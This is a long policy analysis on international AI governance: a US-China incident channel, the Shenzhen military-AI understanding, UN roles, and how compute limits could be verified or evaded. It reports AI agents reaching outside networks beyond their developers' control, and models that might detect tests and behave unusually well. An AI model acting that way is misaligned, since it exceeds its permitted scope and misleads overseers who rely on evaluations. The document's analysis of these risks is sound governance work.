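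Analysts disagree with the Chinese account about how strict the incident channel should be. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information and imposes no enforceable commitments. Officials would use it routinely so that it works in an emergency, and would handle clearly hostile acts by either state elsewhere. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but a government could stay silent without breaking a promise, so its silence would mean little. Officials may also be unable to tell at first whether an incident is hostile and should be handled elsewhere.

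A written threshold for reporting would help in either design. For example, both governments could agree to report any AI agent that had operated outside its developer's control for more than an hour and reached a foreign network. Each could then prepare its companies to pass on the facts, and a failure to report, if discovered, would at least be recognisable as a breach.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

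Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description of it varied. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

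These versions would allow very different things. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would bar a warship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would allow that, and would also allow a drone to fire at targets it chose itself in a war that a human had already started.

The Chinese account was much vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article did not mention weapons or military decisions. Xi had said much the same about AI in general in September. He may have agreed to something specific in private, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a promise.

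Udinmwen (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said whether the term covers a cyberattack. A human might be "involved" by approving each target, by watching a screen with the power to stop an attack, or only by giving the first order. Neither government has proposed a way to check compliance.

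The narrow version of the understanding probably requires nothing new, since no government is known to let a machine start a major military operation. It would be a shallow agreement by the standard of Downs and colleagues. It could still be useful if officers from both militaries used it to compare how they keep humans in control, because each side would learn which automatic responses to expect from the other in a crisis.

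That same week, American diplomats in Geneva helped weaken the proposal on autonomous weapons. The administration was more willing to make a vague promise to its main rival than to accept precise wording from a large conference.

The understanding did not slow the competition either. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at a summit of the G20 (the largest economies) in Miami. They have tariffs to settle there, but could also put the understanding in writing.

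### Do these forums replace the UN or prepare the way for it?

| Forum | Is the United States in it? | Is China in it? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, at working level | Yes | Discussing civilian AI |
| WAICO | No | Yes, as founder | Cooperation on AI development |
| Pax Silica | Yes, as founder | No | Securing supply chains |
| AI summits | Yes | Yes | Broad declarations |
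| Network of safety institutes | Yes | No | Testing models |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | Yes | Managing risks and incidents |

Direct talks between the United States and China have taken over the task of exchanging warnings. Logogram favours keeping the incident channel bilateral because the two countries lead in frontier AI and more participants would add costs and competing political aims. The argument is persuasive for urgent messages, because a government is more likely to admit an embarrassing accident to one rival in confidence than to 192 other states.

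The two governments could also first reach an agreement between themselves that leads to wider rules, as Washington and Moscow did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, the General Assembly could recommend it to all other states. Some people on both sides favour starting with small steps like this. Helberg prefers to coordinate on particular harms, and a Tsinghua University expert quoted by AI Safety China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends narrow work on shared terms, safety evaluation, joint exercises and incident communication.

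For this to happen, the two governments would have to publish what they agree on. So far they have issued separate summaries with different names and contents, so other countries have no common text to adopt.

A more pessimistic view is that states choose whichever forum has the weakest rules. This is hard to test because none of the forums in the table has strict rules to avoid. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration even though it was voluntary. The main binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security. It would therefore leave out much of what rival powers fear from each other.

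Competition between forums may do more harm by discouraging organisers from asking much of governments. The summit organisers broadened their subject from safety to impact, and China and the United States are both recruiting members with offers of technology or investment. A government that both want to recruit can ask for chips and training without promising anything about safety. For now, the direct talks seem more likely than either WAICO or Pax Silica to produce a useful rule, because they include both leading states and already deal with a shared danger.

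### The states outside the room

At most 64 countries signed either the WAICO agreement or the American-led statement of June 2026, so at least 129 UN members signed neither. Other countries have no seat in the US-China dialogue, even if they signed, though an AI accident could affect them first.

This has already happened to Australia, when an OpenAI agent entered its health statistics database. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. A channel between the United States and China would not have carried a warning to Australia. Australia at least has close ties with the United States and its companies, while a country such as Paraguay or Zambia might not know whom to call.

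Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a wider dependence, in which many countries must choose between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, with little say over the standards for either. Anthropic's foreign customers experienced this dependence in June 2026, when an American order cut off their access to two of the company's models.

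Chatham House suggests that such countries work in smaller coalitions and use the UN to connect those coalitions. The countries could share computing power, as Brazil plans to do through 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. They could also agree on common technical standards. At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed agreeing by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. A company in Nairobi could then test a product once and use the results in several countries, instead of paying for a new certificate in each.

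These steps could reduce costs and give smaller states a stronger collective voice, but Chatham House acknowledges that they cannot bind the United States or China. A health ministry also would not learn from them that a foreign AI agent was inside its network. Washington and Beijing could promise to alert any third country in danger while keeping their channel private, but neither has publicly made that promise.

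## Could compliance with an AI agreement be checked without exposing secrets?

The United States and China have so far made few promises to each other about AI that would need checking. If they agreed to limit the training of frontier models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and the best proof would include much of what each wants to hide. China could show that a data centre had not trained a forbidden model by letting American experts read the code, training data and weights of every model made there. Those experts would then know how to copy the permitted models, and they might learn that the Chinese army uses the building. Even a list of data centres would give an enemy targets in a war.

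A similar problem limited the first nuclear test ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States wanted seven visits, and the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three at most. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

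Governments can make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of methods for checking an AI agreement needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often take their place. Rivals that want a strict agreement soon will therefore have to risk exposing more secrets than if they waited.

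### What an inspector would need to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. They assume that each government first declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for. An inspector then has to establish that:

1. the declared work is what the chips actually did
2. that work followed the rules
3. the declared clusters did no other large jobs
4. no large clusters are missing from the declaration

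A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part of the verification system. Perfect records from every declared site would be of little use if the government also had a secret site.

Inspectors can check some compliance without seeing the secrets. Suppose China has to show that a model cannot help design a biological weapon. China and the United States could set up a small computing cluster that both of them guard. American staff would supply the machines and make sure they ran the agreed test. Chinese staff would control the room around the machines, block radio signals and search everyone who left. The model would go in, and only the word "pass" or "fail" would come out. The United States would get a result that did not depend on Chinese machines, without China having to hand over the model.

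### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four parts of the task.

AI chips could keep records of their own work. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data that produced a given model. This would give inspectors a more complete view than any outside measurement, but a cheat could try to break the chip's security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and a government has far greater resources. Washington would also distrust chips from Huawei, and Beijing would distrust those from NVIDIA. Engineers can seldom repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million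 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used existing security features in a trial of confidential model tests, but those features are probably not strong enough to stop a determined state.

Network taps are separate devices, so inspectors using them would not have to rely on the AI chips. The taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and inspectors would compare it with the traffic expected from the declared work. A cheat could encrypt the traffic or keep it inside a server, where the tap could not reach it. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware for taps to cover every link between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record the traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic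 and does not address undeclared sites.

Sensors could measure the chips' power use, heat and electromagnetic signals. If a data centre used much more electricity than its declared work required, inspectors would suspect undeclared work. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared training run on trusted machines to check the result. A cheat might invent training records that pass such a spot check, or hide a smaller job within the margin of error. At a site with 200,000 chips, the size of xAI's Colossus in 2025, an error of 5% could hide the work of 10,000 chips. As of April 2026, methods for proving how a developer trained a model still needed research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

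Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Staff would see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and be able to report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward. Large projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. A government could evade the programme by using a small, carefully vetted team and watching its members closely. Evasion will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

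Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Both governments could agree on a narrow list of questions in advance to protect unrelated secrets. Interviews need no new technology, but they fail if staff can lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

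Finally, national intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, as they already do, through informants, intercepted messages and hacking. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency that will not reveal its sources has trouble convincing other countries, and a state with good counterintelligence can evade detection. Spying also protects the other side's secrets least, since an agency looking for violations will keep whatever else it finds.

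The layers that rely on people can strengthen the technical ones. A government that wanted to alter thousands of chips would need designers, factory workers and technicians, any of whom might reveal the plan. For now, an agreement would depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but concluded that states could probably evade the technical layers until research had advanced substantially. This research has received little funding. Baker's team counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known chip-based proposal, while the hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion.

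### Chips that can prove what they did

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes that proposal, called flexHEG, in detail. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign them. Thousands of these devices could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statement would not reveal the exact number or anything else about the model.

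If someone tried to open the case, a separate mechanism would erase the secret key the device uses to sign its statements, so it could no longer sign them. Its owners could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

Petrie and colleagues want the device to do the job of a neutral inspector because they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trusted. But China would suspect a sealed American box of sending secrets to Washington, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one of ignoring violations. The designers therefore want the whole design to be public. Each government could study the plans and software for hidden functions, then take apart a random sample of finished devices to check that they matched. Both would also have to monitor the factories, since a manufacturer could tamper with the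 devices even if the design was sound.

But a government planning to cheat can study the same plans for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might publish only some details of their methods, so that a cheat could not prepare for every check. Secrecy makes sense for the timing of a test or the choice of samples, but it would not work for a device inside a rival's data centre, because the rival would have to accept parts it could not examine.

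FlexHEG devices could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run that passed an agreed limit. Their designers suggest that each device might have to install new software about every three months or stop the AI chip from working. Whoever controlled the updates could then withhold them to shut down another country's data centres. A group of states could share that control, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists for schemes in which several parties must approve a training run, and that nobody has settled what happens if one party fails to respond. Rivals may find it easier to accept a device that only reports.

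In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects the full system to go mainly into new chips, and older chips to keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. A government could use those older chips for work the agreement forbids.

### How large would a hidden site have to be?

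Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of them secretly plans a run of that size. Each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The number of chips needed is therefore:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

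At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 45 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. These data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100 chips fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

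A patient government could use fewer chips for longer. A tenth of the chips could do the same amount of computing in ten times as many days.

| Length of the run | Chips | Power | Would satellite images reveal an unconcealed site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Very probably |
| 405 days | 7,100 | 10 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 900 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Probably not |

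Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip instead of 1.4. At that power, the shortest run would need 32 megawatts and the longest 3.2. The answers for those two runs would not change, but a run of only about 290 days could keep a site below 10 megawatts.

An agreement that works makes it more attractive to cheat by training a model slowly. In an open race, a model that took two and a half years to train would probably be out of date before it was finished. But if an agreement held everyone else back, that model could be the most capable in the world.

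A longer run also gives informants and spies more time to discover it. If the chance of discovery were 5% in each period of 90 days, it would be 5% for the short run but about 40% for the long one. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because a site with a tenth of the chips would probably employ fewer people who might talk.

The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of public images. In that analysis, a computer program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government could disguise a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

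For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace the owners of many of the others but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for about thirty secret runs of 32,000 chips each.

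Smuggling adds to the problem. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that large-scale smuggling is undermining American export controls and examines whether chips could report where they are. A chip might do so by answering signals from several computers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer must come from nearby. The method reveals only a rough location, which helps protect military secrets. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer in its place from somewhere else.

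### Why a fixed limit wears out

A limit of 10²⁶ operations is useful only while dangerous models need at least that much training. Experts already disagree on the right figure. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the threshold for a ban anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ training operations, a thousandfold difference.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years the 32,000-chip project would need only 4,000 chips for 90 days and less than 6 megawatts of power. The limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to cover the same ability, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

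Recent progress may be faster than the negotiators of such a limit would have expected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Pretraining loss for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

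More computing power could explain part of this fall, so the fall alone does not show that training has become seven times as efficient. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used the extra chips it had gathered. If so, the fast pace may not last. Either way, a treaty's limit would be out of date, because a single company can apply years of improvements in a few months.

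Some researchers would therefore limit the loss instead of the computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one who considers loss a much better guide than computing because it also captures gains in efficiency. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's figures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

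Checking a model's loss without exposing secrets is also harder than checking computing. Satellites and power meters do not measure loss, so an inspector needs access to the model. Both countries would have to use the same test text, and a developer that had seen the text could train its model on it. Publishing the results also reveals information to competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give them a clearer picture of where the company stands.

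A government can also avoid a fixed limit by dividing the work among several sites. If it spread the 32,000 chips over five data centres, each would have about 6,400 chips and use 9 megawatts. The training run could still take roughly 90 days if the sites exchanged data efficiently, and each site would be too small for satellite images to reveal reliably. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside. It could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check these links without seeing any code, but only at sites they knew about.

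Released weights cause a different problem, because once a developer has published them, anyone can build on the model and skip the most expensive part of development. One of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would therefore limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. A hundred chips could perform that many operations in 29 days, and they would fit in a shipping container. Satellites are unlikely to spot the container, and tracking chips in such small quantities would mean monitoring many ordinary businesses and universities.

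Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given ability indefinitely. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced projects, so that governments learn about new dangers early and can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. On that view, a limit of only a few years could still be worth having.

### Which promises could anyone check?

Inspectors can count things and measure electricity far more easily than they can judge what a government intends. Promises about AI that inspectors can check by counting or measuring are therefore much better suited to an agreement between rivals.

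| Promise | What inspectors would examine | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep certain chips switched off | Seals, cameras and the power supply | Good, with existing equipment |
| Own no more than an agreed number of chips | Factory records and data centres | Good for new chips, weaker for those already sold |
| Train no model above an agreed size | Chip records, power use and reruns of samples | Good at declared sites once the technology is ready, poor at small hidden ones |
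| Test each frontier model before release | The model itself, on secure machines | Fair for whether the test took place, weaker for what the result means |
| Stop certain kinds of AI research | Staff, code and experiments | Weak |
| Keep a human in control of weapons | Weapons' software and combat records | Very poor |
| Use AI only for peaceful purposes | Plans and intentions | Very poor |

A complete stop is easier to check than a partial limit, and it exposes fewer secrets. Inspectors who only need to confirm that a data centre has no power do not have to know what its chips were doing before. But a complete stop is also the most disruptive option, because the same chips may serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users.

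Research is hard to check because a small team can work on a better training method with far fewer chips than a frontier model needs. But Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover research, since better methods would otherwise cancel out the limits on computing. He lists 28 possible checks, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and he warns that others may prove undesirable. Foreign inspectors searching a government's laboratories for banned research would also see research that the agreement allows.

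Human control of weapons is even harder to verify. A drone may need only a small model on a single chip, which is too little computing for inspectors to track. Petrie and colleagues consider putting a guarantee processor in the drone to report what its software allows, but they say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip when a conflict begins. After an attack, the best evidence would be the drone's record of who approved the target, but that record would also show an enemy how the army finds its targets. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is a promise about human control of weapons, and neither government could prove that it was keeping that promise.

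Intended use raises the same difficulty more broadly, because one model can serve both defence and attack. Negotiators can sometimes restrict where a model runs instead of what it is used for. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could allow a civilian model to run only on approved chips in known civilian data centres. The model's presence on a military computer would then be a violation, whatever the army meant to do with it. The American consultants of 1946 used the same reasoning when they proposed that only an international authority should run plutonium plants. Both rules are easier to check because they prohibit harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

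### Who should do the checking?

The rivals could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. They have the strongest reason to look hard, and intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, but they also have the strongest reason to steal what they see. Escorts from the host country accompanied nuclear inspectors, which helps protect secrets like the inside of a missile factory. Escorts are less useful for protecting AI secrets, because a model worth billions of dollars can fit on one small storage device.

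International inspectors could more easily convince the inspected state of their good faith. According to Baker and colleagues, an international body might take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence, though governments could share some of theirs. The nuclear agency's experience suggests that such sharing can work, but it leaves the staff partly dependent on what one rival chooses to tell them about the other. Baker and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A Chinese engineer, for example, might speak more freely to a Brazilian than to an American.

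Automated checks would expose the least. A fixed program can examine a model's weights and return only a pass or a fail, but its programmers must foresee every way of cheating. An AI system could adapt its questions as it went, as a human expert does, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. But both countries would first have to agree on which AI system to trust. China would be very unlikely to accept a model from an American company, and the country being inspected might try to deceive or hijack whichever system they chose.

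These approaches work best together. Devices could handle the models and code, which are the most sensitive material, while international staff installed the devices, checked the seals and counted the chips. The rivals' own agencies could keep looking for undeclared sites, which they will do regardless of an agreement's terms. American and Chinese experts have begun to study what might be acceptable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two governments can cooperate.

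Someone would also have to decide what to do about unclear evidence. If a data centre used 5% more electricity than its declared work required, the cause might be a secret project or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps, from a request for an explanation to a closer investigation, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. People have to judge whether the explanation is good enough, because a device can only measure the extra electricity. The accused government is more likely to accept that judgement from international staff than from its rival, provided it has agreed beforehand to let the staff decide.

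## Which roles have been proposed for the UN, and how does each stand up?

The most demanding role proposed for the UN is to have an international staff judge whether the United States or China has broken an AI agreement. Other proposed roles are much less demanding, and the table starts with the one that needs the least consent from governments.

| Role | An ordinary day's work | Who has to agree |
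|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts compare studies and draft a report | A majority of the General Assembly |
| Norms and definitions | Diplomats negotiate a text | A majority to adopt it, and each state that is meant to follow it |
| Incident contacts | Staff test a contact list, and governments pass on warnings | Each government that joins, and again each time it sends a warning |
| Standards and shared tests | Engineers write tests, and regulators accept one another's results | Each national regulator, and the companies that own the models |
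| A treaty with inspectors | Inspectors check chips, seals and records | Every state that the treaty binds |

### Scientific assessment

The Scientific Panel already does this job. A majority in the Assembly could appoint it over American objections, and no government has to approve its findings. But the Panel needs companies to share unpublished evidence.

Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua. Neither the United States nor China can supply such evidence to the other as convincingly. Their leaders could accept every finding in the Panel's report and keep racing, although evidence of danger to themselves might make racing look less attractive. The Panel's role is inexpensive and hard to block, so it is worth having even if its influence is slow.

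Some supporters want the Panel to do more. Writing before it had met, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation expected it to validate safety data, define how to evaluate models and recommend benchmarks for releasing them (*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The Panel has since decided against making policy recommendations. A benchmark for release would come close to telling companies what they may sell, which would give both rivals a strong reason to fight over who sits on the Panel.

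### Norms and definitions

The General Assembly can adopt a norm by majority vote, but outvoted governments have little reason to follow it. On 25 November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would endorse the UN as a forum for talks between governments about civilian AI. Fifteen months earlier, the Assembly had created the Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, but fewer than half of the participating countries voted for this draft, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The EU had praised the Dialogue in July, so it was probably objecting to this text rather than to any UN role.

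The cyber norms suggest that a voluntary rule does little to stop a major power from doing something it considers important. Common definitions would require less of states. If Washington, Beijing and Nairobi all defined a serious AI incident the same way, none would have to give up a capability, and each could see whether the others were reporting the same kinds of event. Incident warnings, shared tests and treaties would all need such definitions, so diplomats could usefully start there. They should aim for a short text that nearly everyone accepts, because a longer one that passed by 79 votes to 57 would leave out many of the countries whose reports matter most.

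### Incident contacts

The UN already runs a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, and it could add people who deal with AI. If a company found that its AI agent had entered a foreign network, its government would look up the right official in the other country and pass on the facts.

The incidents of 2026 illustrate how useful a quick warning could be. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. If OpenAI had noticed and sent a warning on the first day, Hugging Face could have had four more days to limit the damage. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' real systems during tests.

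Governments will be tempted to stay silent about their most embarrassing accidents, but the victim can use the directory too. A health ministry that found a strange agent among its records could ask Washington and Beijing whether a company in either country was running it. A government might lie, but it would risk the company or a whistleblower later revealing the truth.

A directory would work well for accidents, especially for countries that the American-Chinese channel leaves out. It would work best if each government also required its companies to report incidents promptly. It would do nothing about deliberate attacks, which no government would announce.

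### Standards and shared tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts test results from a laboratory in another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI companies would welcome this, since they would rather not give a dozen governments slightly different information or repeat the same tests many times. If the national safety institutes agreed on the best way to test a model for a given danger, and their governments then required that method, it would in effect be an international standard.

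The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is an obvious UN body for some of this work. Its members include both the United States and China, companies take part in its technical groups, and its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. It has long written standards for connecting telephone networks, and a network that ignores them may be unable to exchange calls with others. But an AI model can still work if its developer skips a safety test, so regulators or large customers would have to insist on the test.

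A shared test could also mislead every country that relies on it. If a model detected the test and behaved unusually well, all of them would wrongly trust the model. Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing their methods, so that more laboratories can look for faults, and by keeping the right to run further tests. Regulators could also agree on how to conduct a test but disagree about what result is good enough.

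The network of safety institutes has the most experience testing frontier models, but China is not a member. China does belong to the ITU, which lacks comparable access to the models. The institutes could therefore develop tests and the ITU could help spread them. This would save companies money and help countries that have no testers of their own. It would do less to build trust between the rivals until American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests on the same models and compared results.

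### A roadmap for the Global Dialogue

Camelli and de Mooij propose combining several of these roles in one document, a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Governments would negotiate it through the Global Dialogue and submit it to the General Assembly. The roadmap would have six intended outcomes, each with its own annex.

| Intended outcome | What the annex would contain |
|---|---|
| Shared capacity to assess frontier AI | Common tests, risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency |
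| Safeguards for public information | A declaration on authentic content, elections and human responsibility |
| Fairer access to compute, data and skills | Regional computing hubs, multilingual data and a voluntary fund |
| Accountable use of AI by governments | Guidelines for buying, auditing and supervising it |
| Fewer conflicts between national rules | Minimum documentation and templates for mutual recognition |
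| A clearer division of work between institutions | Options including a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory |

The annex on frontier AI matters most to the rivalry. The Scientific Panel and national regulators would develop the evaluation framework together, building on work by the ITU and the G7. A Chinese official could then read an American test report and know what its risk categories meant. But the framework would not give anyone the right to test a model, and Camelli and de Mooij accept that access to models depends on the companies that build them.

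Putting six subjects in one document gives more countries a reason to support it. A government that mainly wants computing power might accept rules on disclosure in return. But a dispute over online speech could hold up the annex on testing. The timetable is also too long. Camelli and de Mooij propose 24 months of consultation, drafting and negotiation. Even if that work had begun at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, it would end four months after the last session the Assembly has authorised. They also hoped the first session would settle the Roadmap's outline, but it produced only the co-chairs' summary. Governments could still negotiate the annex on frontier AI separately.

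### An agency for AI and a treaty on chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades:

- National regulation would require companies to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it. They would also have to guard the model against theft, accept audits of their data centres and share safety tests.
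- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together.

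At first the agency's staff would spend much of their time comparing what companies had promised with what independent testers found. Later they might visit data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Every member would have to consent to this and pass laws that made its companies cooperate.

Belfield answers several criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. Some critics say that governments disagree about the danger of AI, and he replies that tests of new models will give them better evidence. Others object that software is intangible, but Belfield points out that training it takes physical resources. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. Several steps in making those chips each depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Some critics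 call the IAEA a failure, but Belfield says that most assessments find it remarkably successful.

Belfield's reply about physical infrastructure is convincing for training but does not cover models that someone has already copied. It also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

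The plan has a more serious problem as a way to restrain the two rivals. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of spying. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would put limited pressure on Beijing. An offer to restore access might persuade Beijing to accept inspections, and Belfield notes that his agreement could provide a way to restore it. But American officials tightened the export controls in November 2026 and seem unlikely to make such an offer soon.

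He also discusses a less intrusive plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that, like the UN's civil aviation agency, would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Its auditors would check whether the American regulator supervised OpenAI properly, but would not usually enter OpenAI's data centres. Governments might accept this more easily because companies would reveal their secrets only to their own regulator. But the plan would do little to reassure Beijing if Chinese officials suspected that the American government was helping a company to cheat.

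### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed and strictest proposal is a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction.

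The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²² operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and chips.

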